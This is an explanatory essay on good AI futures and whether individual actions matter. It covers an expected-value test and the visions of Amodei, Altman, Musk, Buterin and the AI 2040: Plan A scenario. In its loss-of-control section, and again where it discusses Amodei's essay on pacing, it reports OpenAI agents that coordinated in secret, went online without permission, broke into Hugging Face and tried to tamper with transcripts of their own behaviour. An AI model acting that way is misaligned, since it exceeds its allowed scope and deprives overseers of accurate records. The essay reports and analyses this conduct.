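# Good AI futures and whether what individuals do now matters for them

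## What a good AI outcome is, and what it means for an action to matter

A good AI outcome is a future in which advanced artificial intelligence (AI) causes no lasting catastrophe and its benefits reach most people. Researchers and philosophers have described many such futures, but they disagree about how likely any of them is. They also disagree about whether anything an ordinary person does now affects either the chances of a good outcome or that person's own life, partly because they use the same words to mean different things.

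### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do nearly all mental work at least as well as skilled humans. This is close to the glossary definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence to which over 100 experts contributed. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI more loosely as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) objects that this leaves open which tasks qualify and how many make "most". *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) cites press reports of an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft under which AGI arrives only when OpenAI has systems that can generate at least $100 billion in profits. Because definitions differ this much,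 people who disagree about when AGI will arrive may have different events in mind.

Superintelligence is a step further up: AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task.

An AI system is aligned if it reliably pursues what its designers or users intend, or what is good. These aims can differ, and Bengio and colleagues point out that the intentions can belong to developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. A system that faithfully serves a would-be dictator is aligned with its user. Alignment therefore helps towards a good outcome but does not guarantee one.

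An intelligence explosion is very rapid AI progress caused by AI systems doing AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a 2026 paper by Chan, Winter and colleagues, including senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, describes how this could happen. AI systems take over researchers' work and produce better AI systems, which then do still more of the work. But research also gets harder as the easy discoveries run out. The paper represents the balance between these two effects with a number r, the returns to research effort. Once AI does all the research, progress speeds up if r is above 1 and fades if r is below 1. The paper cites estimates from three subfields of AI that range from 1.2 to 1.9. If r stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, progress would reach ten times today's pace in about a year and a half. Both conditions are very uncertain,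 because the data are thin, the evidence is mixed on whether a shortage of computing power would stall the process, and there is no direct evidence on how much long training runs would slow it.

The first half of the loop has recently become visible inside the companies. By Anthropic's own count, AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of its approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. The share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from about 1% to 26% within a few months of 2026. Chan and colleagues add that productivity gains have not yet reached the level that would set off an explosion, though they think newer systems are getting close.

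An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or another permanent loss of nearly all the value the future could have had. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives cases in which humanity survives but the loss is still that large: a nuclear war after which people live at subsistence level and advanced civilisation never returns, or a worldwide totalitarian regime, made permanent by technology, under which most future people lead miserable lives.

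### What a good outcome has to avoid, and what it has to deliver

Loss of control comes first in most accounts. Bengio and colleagues use the term only for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it, and in February 2026 they judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for it. A small preview followed in July, after OpenAI had set roughly 1,200 agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) to take hacking tests in isolation from one another. Chan and colleagues recount that agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face for private information, and tried to tamper with the transcripts of their own behaviour. This was far from a permanent loss of control, but it was a fairly clear example of AI systems acting outside the scope their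 operators had set.

A person with bad aims can misuse a capable AI system even if the system does what it is told. In 2025 several developers put extra safeguards on new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices build biological weapons. With biological weapons, faster AI progress does not help attackers and defenders equally. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture, ship and administer a vaccine.

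A seizure of power is the harm that an aligned system could make worse. Courts, legislatures and rival states can check the powerful only while no single party can vastly outperform the rest, and a large enough lead in AI would let one party do so. Rulers have also always needed willing soldiers and officials, but a ruler who can automate those jobs needs fewer of them.

Mass impoverishment would follow if AI did most paid work and the income went only to its owners. The evidence so far is inconclusive. In research published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues found no effect on overall employment, but some signs of weaker demand for early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as writing. Economists disagree about whether new jobs will make up for the lost ones.

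The last harm is to the AI systems themselves, if they can be harmed. The philosopher William MacAskill raised it in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice. Companies say they want to build AGI, he observed, but nobody has a picture of a good society in which humans live alongside trillions of AI beings on morally decent terms. He said he had "no clue what that good society looks like" either.

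Among the benefits, Chan and colleagues mention medical cures and highly scalable atom-by-atom manufacturing, which an intelligence explosion could bring forward by years or decades. In *You will be OK*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at an AI company, writes that he thinks the most likely result is an improvement in most people's lives as large as the one since pre-industrial times. A good outcome does have to reach most people, and history gives no assurance that new technology will do so quickly. In some countries over half the population already uses AI, while across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share is probably still below 10%.

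### Avoiding catastrophe is a lower standard than doing well

It is easy to slide from "AI does not destroy us" to "AI goes well". The two can be very far apart.

*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) contains a well-known statement of the lower standard. It proposes a rule of thumb called maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any future without an existential catastrophe. Bostrom counts four kinds of future as existential catastrophes, namely extinction, permanent stagnation, a technologically mature civilisation that is "dismally and irremediably flawed", and a mature civilisation that is promising at first but later ruins its own prospects. Every other future counts as OK, and maxipok does not rank one OK future above another.

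MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, separates two ways of improving the future, surviving and flourishing, and argues that a surviving world could still fall far short of what is possible. If, for illustration, extinction scores 0, a peaceful, fairly prosperous but rather unambitious world scores 40, and the best attainable future scores 100, then going from 40 to 100 is a larger gain than going from 0 to 40. Maxipok ignores that larger gain because it treats the 40 and the 100 alike.

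Whether the gap matters in practice depends on how futures are spread along that scale. If nearly all of them score close to 0 or close to 100, avoiding the bottom is the same as reaching the top, and maxipok loses nothing. In Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), MacAskill and Guive Assadi deny that futures are spread this way. Their summary, Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, argues that values, institutions and the distribution of power could become locked in this century, meaning very hard to change for a very long time, and that people can influence what gets locked in. A commenter on the summary at the Effective Altruism Forum replied that most such lock-ins might leave the world less than 10% as good as it would otherwise have been, which would make them existential catastrophes that maxipok already covers. The disagreement is partly about which futures count as existential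 catastrophes. The commenter's objection is reasonable for a future that scores 5, but one that scores 40 is harder to call a catastrophe, and MacAskill and Assadi's case against maxipok depends on their being right about futures like that.

A good AI outcome, as defined at the start, lies between the two standards. A world in which everyone survives while a few thousand people keep all the gains may be OK in Bostrom's sense, but it fails the test of shared benefits. A world in which nearly everyone has cheap medicine and a comfortable income passes, even if it falls well short of a near-best future, which MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse call a "eutopia", or of a "viatopia", a society on track for a eutopia.

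### Influence and personal stake

"Does it matter what I do?" runs two questions together.

An action has influence if it affects whether, or in what form, a good AI outcome comes about. For example, a woman who votes in a town referendum on a new bridge the week before she emigrates may help decide whether it is built, even though she will never cross it. A personal stake is the effect of an action on how the person who takes it fares in a given future. Wearing a seatbelt, for instance, greatly affects how badly the wearer is hurt in a crash, though it doesn't affect whether another driver runs a red light.

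People who discuss AI often answer one of these questions with an argument about the other. In *You will be OK*, Barak advises readers to live day to day on the assumption that they will be OK. One reader accepted this for personal life but said that working to reduce the risk of disaster was a separate matter, which he strongly endorsed. Barak says much the same about his own job. Someone can decide that worrying about AI won't improve their own prospects and still have reason to write to a legislator.

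A person's individual stake depends partly on whether people will do well or badly together. Barak expects that they largely will. The same reader was thinking of worlds with massive inequality, where what a person does now might matter a lot later.

### A test for whether an action matters

Both questions have the same structure, and it fits into one line. Let a be an action and not-a the alternative of leaving it undone. Let w be one way the world may go, described so that the choice itself stays open, and let p(w) be its probability. V(a, w) is the value of what results if the person does a in that world. Then a matters in w only if V(a, w) differs from V(not-a, w), and

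expected worth of a = sum over all w of p(w) × [V(a, w) − V(not-a, w)].

When we assess personal stake, V measures how the chooser's life goes, and when we assess influence, it measures how the world goes. This is ordinary expected value, which Greaves also adopts as the orthodox choice, while allowing that other decision theories would replace it.

For example, a physiotherapist offers a 40-year-old woman with a bad knee a course of exercises that would spare her years of pain. She wonders whether to bother, given what she reads about AI. She sees three possible futures, and the scores are for her own life in each future.

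| Future | Probability | Value with exercises | Value without | Difference | Probability × difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe within a few years | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Good AI outcome, with a cure for knees | 0.3 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Slow change, no cure | 0.5 | 60 | 52 | 8 | 4 |

The knee exercises are worth 4 points, all from the third row, slow change, which is neither the best future nor the worst. Suppose an optimist gives the good outcome a probability of 0.45 and catastrophe 0.05, while a pessimist does the reverse. They disagree seriously about the fate of the world, but both leave 0.5 for slow change, so both value the exercises at 4 points.

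If the exercises are tedious enough to take 1 point off the outcome in every future, the differences become −1, −1 and 7, and the total falls to 3. She should still do them. If slow change had a probability of only 0.1, the total would be 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, and she should not. So a future in which an action achieves nothing can still count against it, because the action's downsides occur there too.

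A person's action affects the outcome only in futures where it decides whether things go well or badly. In all other futures, the result is the same whatever she does. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that her action is decisive in bringing about the good outcome, it raises the chance of that outcome by 0.1 percentage points, so it is worth a thousandth of the difference in value between the good outcome and the bad one.

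Barak states an informal version of the rule. If there is a probability X of doom that is beyond a person's control, he writes, it is best to focus on the remaining 1 − X, which the person does control. This is nearly right, but good futures can be just as far beyond control as bad ones, as in the second row of the table, and some bad ones may be partly within it. The test sorts futures by how much difference an action makes in them, not by whether they are good or bad.

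### Two reasons people give for saying that nothing matters

The first reason is that the good future is too unlikely to be worth planning for or working towards. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, holds that an AGI built reasonably soon would very likely wipe out all value in the universe. *Mourning a life without AI* says advanced AI will more likely than not kill every human within 20 years. But the essay also gives some chance to a utopia where people live for billions of years, and on expected value its author anticipates a better life than in a world without recent AI progress. In the test, this reason is a claim about p(w), that the futures in which effort would help are too improbable to count.

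The second reason is that other people decide. A handful of companies train the most capable systems, a few governments might restrain them, and everyone else has no say. This claim implies that the difference V(a, w) − V(not-a, w) is zero or near zero for almost everybody, however likely the good future is. Even careful writers are inconsistent about whether individuals are among those who decide. Bengio and colleagues write in their introduction that decisions by "developers, governments, communities, and individuals" will shape the path of AI, but the list in their conclusion, "developers, governments, institutions, and communities", omits individuals.

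## Visions of abundance, health and shared power

Anyone who thinks a good AI outcome is too unlikely to plan for, or entirely in other people's hands, needs some idea of how it would come about. The best-known published descriptions differ on this. In some, AI would speed up science or make goods so cheap that nobody has to work. Others focus more on who controls AI than on how much it can do. Several of the writers run AI companies, so they know the technology well but also have a product to sell.

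### A century of biology in ten years

Dario Amodei, a former biologist and the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, published one of the most detailed of these visions in October 2024. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes what could happen in the five to ten years after "powerful AI" arrives, if everything goes right. By powerful AI he means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and thought it could come as early as 2026.

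He mainly predicts that biology and medicine would then make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10. He expects medicine to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, cure most genetic ones, prevent Alzheimer's, and possibly cut cancer cases and deaths by 95% or more. He thinks human lifespan might double to about 150 years. The same speed-up in neuroscience, he thinks, would probably cure most mental illness. The essay also covers poverty, peace and government, and work and meaning, but he is less confident about these.

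Amodei bases this prediction on his estimate that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of all progress in biology. One of his examples is the gene-editing technique CRISPR. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system it comes from, but they took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. To Amodei, the delay suggests a shortage of insight rather than equipment. Such discoveries also tend to come from the same few scientists, often working with little money, and many don't depend on one another. Millions of AI systems could therefore look for them in parallel, and he guesses they would find them at least ten times as fast.

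Hindsight makes this argument look stronger than it is, because CRISPR now seems overdue. In 1990, biologists had many odd features of bacteria to investigate and no easy way to tell which one mattered. Even a cleverer biologist might have had to test many of them.

Amodei's cancer forecast also requires more than fitting a century of ordinary progress into less time, even by his own figures. He notes that cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year for decades. At that rate, they would fall by 64% in another 50 years and by 87% in another 100, and a 95% cut would take nearly 150 years.

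### Why more intelligence helps only so much

Amodei takes a middle position between the idea that superhuman AI would transform the world within days and the idea that it would add very little because real-world data and social obstacles set the pace. He draws on economics to argue that extra intelligence is little use to a project that lacks something else it needs, just as extra pilots are little use to an air force that has run out of planes.

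He names five things that a project might lack or run up against:

- **Speed of the outside world.** Cells take days to grow and human trials take years, however clever the person waiting for the results.
- **Data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories, but accelerators give them too little data to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** In a chaotic system small errors grow so quickly that an enormous increase in computing power lets anyone predict only slightly further ahead.
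- **Human constraints.** Laws, habits and governments slow things down, and an aligned AI would not break the law to get round them.
- **Physical law.** Nothing travels faster than light, and every computation needs some minimum of energy.

All of these limits except physical law loosen with time. For instance, AI might find a way to learn from cells in a dish what researchers can now learn only from live animals. But finding such methods takes time, and Amodei is very sceptical that biology could make 100 years of progress in one year, because too many experiments would have to work the first time.

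### Drugs still have to pass trials

The obvious objection to the forecast for medicine is that even a perfect drug designed by AI would have to go through slow clinical trials. Amodei replies that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life and has significant side effects, so researchers need a huge trial to tell whether it is worth taking. More effective drugs do need smaller trials. The number of patients required is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works three times as well needs about a ninth as many. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against Covid in nine months, and Amodei concludes that a very effective drug might take about a year from start to finish, which would leave time for several rounds of trial and error within the decade.

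However, a trial with fewer patients is not always shorter. Covid was so common that the vaccine trials produced results within months, but it might take decades to show that a drug slows ageing. Amodei accepts this, but hopes researchers will find a reliable biological marker that shows early on whether such a drug works. His forecast for lifespan depends heavily on that. He also concedes that even if researchers doubled the human lifespan within ten years, they might not know it by then.

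Amodei seems to see regulation as a bigger obstacle in his later writing. In his 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he says that a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European regulatory process. He warns that without reform, AI will "simply jam or overload this system".

The number of drug generations that fit into a decade depends on which figure applies. If a drug takes one year, researchers can learn from one generation before designing the next, and can do so several times. If it takes seven or eight, only drugs that enter the process in the first two or three years come out within ten, and none come out within five. AI could still send many more drugs through at once, so patients might get a large batch of new treatments towards the end of the decade. But that would be only one generation of drugs, not the many that make up a century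 of progress.

Amodei wants regulators to start writing standards under which AI simulations could replace some animal tests and statistical comparison groups could replace some patients in a trial. He also wants them to accept early biological signs of success in place of some long-term outcomes. His forecast about science therefore depends partly on whether regulators and legislators agree to these changes.

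Patients also have to get the drugs and agree to take them. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei argues that medicine is adopted more readily than technologies such as nuclear power, because doctors generally use a drug once they have it. He guesses that about half of the health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years. He cites the eradication of smallpox as a precedent, though that took until the 1970s, nearly two centuries after the first vaccine. Some people will also refuse AI-developed treatments, and Amodei does not think it ethical to force them.

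The evidence from AI-assisted biology so far is stronger for discovery than for later stages. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, won its creators a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. In 2025 the journal *Nature Medicine* published a 71-patient trial of rentosertib, a drug for a fatal scarring disease of the lungs. The company Insilico Medicine had used AI to choose the drug's target in the body and to design the molecule. Over 12 weeks, patients who took 60 milligrams once a day became able to breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air, while those on a placebo lost 20. This is encouraging, but the trial was small and mainly tested safety, so the drug still needed larger and longer trials.

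Powerful AI could therefore plausibly lead to many new drugs within ten years of its arrival, especially for infections and other illnesses where a good treatment shows its effect quickly. Curing most diseases in that time would require trials and approvals several times faster than today's, which better laboratory science can't guarantee.

### Poverty, government and work

Amodei is less sure that AI can make poor countries rich, because corruption and weak institutions hold them back and more intelligence does not obviously fix either. His "dream scenario" is economic growth of 20% a year in the developing world, about twice the rate of the fastest-growing East Asian economies in the late 20th century. Half of that growth would come from better economic decisions made with AI's help and half from the spread of new technology. He says this would bring sub-Saharan Africa, where output per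 person is about $2,000 a year, to China's current level of roughly $13,000 in five to ten years. At 20% a year, $2,000 grows to about $5,000 in five years and $12,400 in ten, so reaching that level would take slightly more than ten years, and longer once population growth is included.

He sees no strong reason to expect AI to advance peace or democracy, since it also makes propaganda and surveillance more effective. He proposes that a coalition of democracies take the lead in AI by securing the supply of chips and keeping them from rivals. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and would share the benefits with countries that support it. This plan offers a way to counter foreign dictators, but it does much less to stop a seizure of power inside the coalition, whose governments would control the strongest AI.

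He is relaxed about whether people will find meaning in a world where AI does everything better. He observes that most people aren't the best in the world at anything, and it doesn't seem to bother them much. He worries more about how they will get an income. He expects AI to become so cheap and capable in the long run that the present economic system stops making sense, and he suspects that even a large universal basic income would be only a small part of the answer.

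The essay describes a world in which everything goes right, so it assumes that AI is aligned and says little about how developers would keep control of millions of genius-level AI systems. Ordinary people appear mostly as patients and as citizens who demand access to new treatments and fight for democracy.

### How Amodei's emphasis changed in 2026

Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, turns to the risks: AI systems that act against human interests, terrorists who use AI to cause mass destruction, seizures of power, economic disruption, and unforeseen side effects. He still thinks humanity's odds are good if it acts decisively and carefully. He is also more definite about who should pay, calling for progressive taxes, perhaps aimed at AI companies in particular. He warns that billionaires who won't support a well-designed tax will get a bad one "designed by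 a mob", and says that Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth.

In that essay he called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would keep going. He thought democracies could at most slow down slightly, by denying those countries chips and using the resulting lead to work more carefully.

By September, Amodei was asking for a slowdown. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors. In 2024 he had discussed that possibility only in a footnote and expected its effect to be smaller than people might imagine. Second, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and he worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take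 over computers across the whole internet.

His plan has three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Anthropic has committed to doing this on its own. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. He still insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

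None of this changed his forecast for medicine. In 2024 he wrote that, if powerful AI came soon, the cures could arrive 7 to 12 years later, between 2031 and 2036. In September 2026 he wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, which gives the same dates. Yet he also hopes that pacing will add a year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability. A delay that short would be worth accepting for a much lower risk of disaster, but people who are already ill would suffer most from it. Amodei knows this kind of loss from experience, since his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later.

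In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk of disaster from AI depends on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it, so it shouldn't be thought of as a roll of the dice with fixed odds. He proposes laws that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. These laws would also pace the most advanced AI and set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development.

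He also says that fairly ordinary people, in this case a handful of job applicants, can influence what AI companies do. When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done this, he says, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. But these applicants are unusually sought after, and he is describing his own company's success.

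Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this mechanism but suspects that some candidates praise a practice just to fit in, which would mislead the other companies about how much the practice matters. His main complaint is that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. The complaint is fair for superintelligence, because safeguards that mostly work on current systems, as Mowshowitz agrees they do, are weak evidence that the same approach will work on systems far more capable than the people supervising them.

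Jack Clark, another co-founder of Anthropic, attached a similar condition to the good outcome in a lecture at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in October. In *Import AI 477*, Clark (2026) writes that humanity can share in the benefits "if we exercise proper foresight and restraint".

### Cheap intelligence and universal high income

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, predicted in *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025) that intelligence and energy would become abundant in the 2030s, as robots build more robots and the price of AI falls towards the cost of the electricity it uses. He also predicted AI systems with new scientific insights by 2026 and robots that do physical tasks by 2027, according to The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism*. The prediction for science has held up fairly well. Clark describes AI as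 beginning to work at the frontier of human science in 2026, sometimes autonomously, although he too works for a company that sells AI.

Altman plans to avoid harm by solving alignment first, and then making superintelligence cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in any person, company or country. He says little about how to do either. He accepts that whole classes of jobs will disappear but expects the world to get rich enough to consider policies it could not afford before.

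In a 2026 interview that The Indian Express quotes, he presents the choice as "AI authoritarianism or liberty" and promises to put AI in people's hands. His vision gives ordinary people a larger role than Amodei's does, but mainly as users. Someone who can use a model still has no say in how the company trains, restricts or prices it. Wide access also makes capable AI available to people who want to misuse it.

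At a conference in Paris in May 2024, Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, described a "benign scenario" in which AI and robots supply all the goods and services anyone wants, and people receive a "universal high income" instead of a basic one. He has not explained how that income would reach everyone. In November 2025 he predicted that work would be optional within 10 to 20 years, and he has since told people not to bother saving for retirement.

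That gap is serious, because an economy can grow enormously while most people get poorer. Suppose an economy produces 100, of which workers receive 60 in wages and owners of capital receive 40. AI then raises output to 400 but cuts the workers' share to 5%. Their wages fall to 20, while the owners receive 380. The government could restore the workers' old income by taxing the owners 40, about 11% of their income, and giving it to the workers. For the workers' income to grow as fast as the economy, the government would need to transfer 220, or about 58%. A universal high income is therefore affordable in this example, but only if the owners agree to pay for it or someone forces them to.

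In his January essay, Amodei argues that democracy ultimately depends on the economy's need for ordinary people, and that the social contract may stop working once that need disappears. Workers would then have to ask for the largest transfer of wealth in history after losing the leverage that strikes give them. Wealth is already very concentrated. Amodei notes that John D. Rockefeller's fortune was about 2% of American output in his day, which would be around $600 billion now, and that Musk has about $700 billion.

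### Spreading power and doing without agents

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, worries that somebody will use AI to dominate everyone else. In *My techno-optimism* (2023) he proposed "d/acc", short for defensive acceleration, with the d also standing for decentralised and democratic. He wants people to speed up technologies that make defence easier than attack, so that society can stay safe without handing control to a single government or company. Examples include air filters and fast vaccines against pandemics, software that its developers can mathematically prove secure, and tools that help people check facts without relying on a central authority.

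D/acc deals with misuse more directly than Altman's picture does. An air filter that is already installed works even against a virus that nobody has identified, so people don't have to wait for a vaccine. Ordinary people and small groups can also build, buy or fund many such defences. But d/acc lacks a strong answer to rapid AI progress. If one developer's AI suddenly pulled far ahead, it might defeat defences that took others years to build. Buterin partly accepts this. In a January 2025 follow-up, he suggested that governments might need the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two in an emergency, which would be a fairly centralised measure.

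The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes beneficial uses of new technology, turned d/acc into one of the two scenarios for 2035 in its *AI Pathways* project. The other scenario, Tool AI, relies on powerful systems that help people with particular tasks but don't pursue goals of their own over long periods. This removes the most direct route to loss of control, because people still make the decisions, but it gives little protection against people who make bad ones. Both scenarios focus more on what the future looks like than on how to get there, whereas the scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* proceeds year by year.

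Tool AI also lacks the autonomy behind much of Amodei's forecast. He stresses that he means a virtual biologist that plans and directs experiments itself, not a tool for analysing data. This autonomy would let millions of copies work at once. With tools like AlphaFold, human scientists still choose the questions and run the laboratories, so their number and working hours limit the pace. Patients would probably wait longer for cures in exchange for a lower risk of losing control. Companies would also have to accept this trade-off, but they already sell agents because customers want work done without supervision.

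## AI 2040: Plan A, a scenario worked out year by year

The AI Futures Project, an American non-profit, published *AI 2040: Plan A* on 9 July 2026. The group is known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which a race between the United States and China ends badly. In the new scenario, the two governments agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The announcement, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), presents this as a recommendation, not a prediction, and the group thinks it is unlikely to happen.

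Thomas Larsen led the six authors. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the organisation, supplied many of the main ideas. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports that the authors wrote a story because they think most AI policy proposals stop seeming workable once someone tries to describe in detail how they would succeed. Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped with the writing, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the scenario takes one liberty by having America make only good decisions. Every other country behaves as it realistically would, which includes trying to cheat.

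The plan is meant to prevent five harms. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview with Kokotajlo, lists them from least to most worrying: misuse by terrorists and other weak groups, mass unemployment, a third world war, concentration of power, and loss of control over AI.

### The deal between the United States and China

In the scenario, Congress passes an AI Transparency Act in 2027, but it changes little. By 2028 AI is the biggest issue in the presidential election, and the data centres under construction cost twice the US military budget. In 2029 the president proposes an international slowdown, and China accepts.

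"AI 2040: Plan A" assumes that America acts wisely but does not assume the same of China, so it has to explain why China would agree to the deal. It argues that Chinese leaders would share the American fears of social disruption and rogue AI. China would also be losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit it. In Rodriguez and Cox (2026), a shorter version of the interview, Kokotajlo compares the deal to the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War. The two countries distrusted and spied on each other, but their staffs coordinated constantly. The comparison is helpful up to a point, but those allies were already at war with Germany, while Chinese and American leaders would have to cooperate against a danger that many of their own advisers might still doubt.

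Most other countries join during 2029, and in 2030 the group, now called the Consortium, settles on four principles.

"Buy time" means banning rapid intelligence explosions so that AI improves at closer to its historical pace. Researchers then have time to check each system before anyone builds a much stronger one. This is the plan's main protection against loss of control.

"Total research transparency" requires companies to publish how they train their most advanced systems, including their alignment methods. Customers' conversations stay private. If outsiders can see how the systems are trained, they can warn people about dangerous practices. Transparency also guards against a seizure of power, because a company would find it much harder to build an AI that is secretly loyal to its chief executive and then sell it to an army.

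"Diffuse AI broadly" largely follows from these two. If nobody is allowed to race ahead and everybody can read the research, dozens of companies in many countries catch up, so no single company or government controls all the best systems.

The last principle, reversibility, deals with a problem the slowdown creates. Factories keep making chips while AI research is held back, so if the deal collapsed, Kokotajlo says, countries would start racing again with perhaps ten or even a hundred times as much computing power. Plan A therefore proposes that each side be able to destroy the chips the other has installed since the deal, which it calls "mutually assured compute destruction", after the nuclear doctrine.

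In the scenario, the United States builds its new data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China builds its own in Canada. If the deal fails, the United States and Canada try to seize the Chinese data centres, and China destroys the chips first. The same happens in reverse in Mongolia. This is supposed to prevent a war, because both countries lose their new hardware without anyone attacking a rival's home territory.

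### Finding the chips and watching them

The plan regulates chips because software is too easy to copy and hide. Only a few factories make advanced AI chips, and a single Dutch company makes the machines those factories depend on. The chips go into data centres that are visible from space and can use as much electricity as a power plant produces.

To begin the search, large buyers declare their purchases, suppliers declare their sales, and analysts from many countries compare the lists. Companies with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents go first (the H100 is an Nvidia chip, used here as a unit of computing power). Within a year the search covers every company with more than about 2,800, or 0.001% of the world's computing power. About 1% of sales can't be traced, mostly because the chips were smuggled or scrapped. Satellite images reveal half of the untraced chips, and governments offer cash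 and amnesty to anyone who declares the rest.

Alexander says the two countries can trace 98.5% of existing chips. Hamamoto, who read the version that was online in October, gives the scenario's figure for hidden chips as no more than about 1%. "AI 2040: Plan A" has been revised repeatedly, so its numbers vary between accounts.

During that first year, all countries stop training new models, though companies can keep running existing ones. Devices in the data centres confirm that nobody is secretly training. Later, the chips move to licensed sites where inspectors from the other side can monitor their use. Alexander thinks the monitoring technology could be ready in one to two years. 80,000 Hours estimates that the initial hardware would cost under $10 billion, and that each new data centre would cost perhaps 0.1 to 1% more. If the technology works, that is a small expense compared with what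 companies already spend.

The few chips that stay hidden limit how long the slowdown can last. "AI 2040: Plan A" calculates that a secret project using them would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. One commenter asked why a secret project would need over ten years to do what an open race would do in about one, especially if it could read everyone else's research. The secret project's shortage of chips explains much of the difference. If progress were proportional to computing power, a project with 1.5% of the world's chips would need 67 years to do what all of them could do in one. Published research would shorten that considerably, but it is hard to say by how much.

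Alexander gives other reasons to hurry. Treaties can break down, as the New START nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia did in 2023 before expiring in 2026, and the Iran nuclear deal barely lasted two years. Chips and algorithms also keep improving. Once a university's computers can train a dangerous AI, inspectors can no longer find everyone who might do it. And if AI could help prevent pandemics or nuclear war, people may die because of a very long delay.

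### Explosive growth and the citizen's dividend

Training resumes in 2030 under a ceiling on AI capabilities that the United States and China raise together. Existing companies such as OpenAI and Alibaba still build and sell the systems. According to Hamamoto, AI and robots do about 20% of all work by economic value in 2032 and about 85% in 2035.

The figures from July, which come from Alexander and 80,000 Hours, differ from those that Hamamoto found in October.

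| | July accounts | October version |
|---|---|---|
| Economic growth | about 85% a year by 2032–33 | about 50% in 2032 |
| Americans in paid work | 8% by 2036–37 | 52% in 2033, 17% in 2038 |
| Yearly dividend per person | $25,000 in 2033, $1.6 million in 2035 | $45,000 in 2032, about $1 million in 2035 |

The dividend is the plan's remedy for mass unemployment. Companies pay for permits to operate AI chips and robots, and the government gives most of the money to American adults. It collects the money before the profits reach the owners, while it still controls the permits.

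The government would still have to want to do this. Alexander says "AI 2040" relies on AI forecasters and advisers that voters and politicians come to trust, and that convince them which policies will work. This seems optimistic, because people might disagree about which AI adviser to believe, as they already do about newspapers.

A million dollars a year would buy different things than it does today, because Plan A predicts that robots will make most goods extremely cheap while land gets more expensive. People could afford almost anything a factory can produce, but perhaps not a house by the sea if all their neighbours had the same income.

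People outside the United States get far less, an average of $1,200 in 2032 and $9,000 in 2035. Plan A describes this as a concession to political reality, not as fair. $9,000 is several times the current output per person in sub-Saharan Africa, so most people would be much richer than they are now. But the gap with Americans grows from about 38 to 1 in 2032 to about 110 to 1 in 2035.

James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, doubts that an economy could grow by 50% in one year. He points out that even 50% over five years would be extraordinary for a rich country. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz also finds the forecasts too optimistic but thinks the plan would still work with much slower growth. He is probably right about the inspections and the limits on AI, but the dividend depends on permits, which would bring in much less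 money if the economy grew at an ordinary rate.

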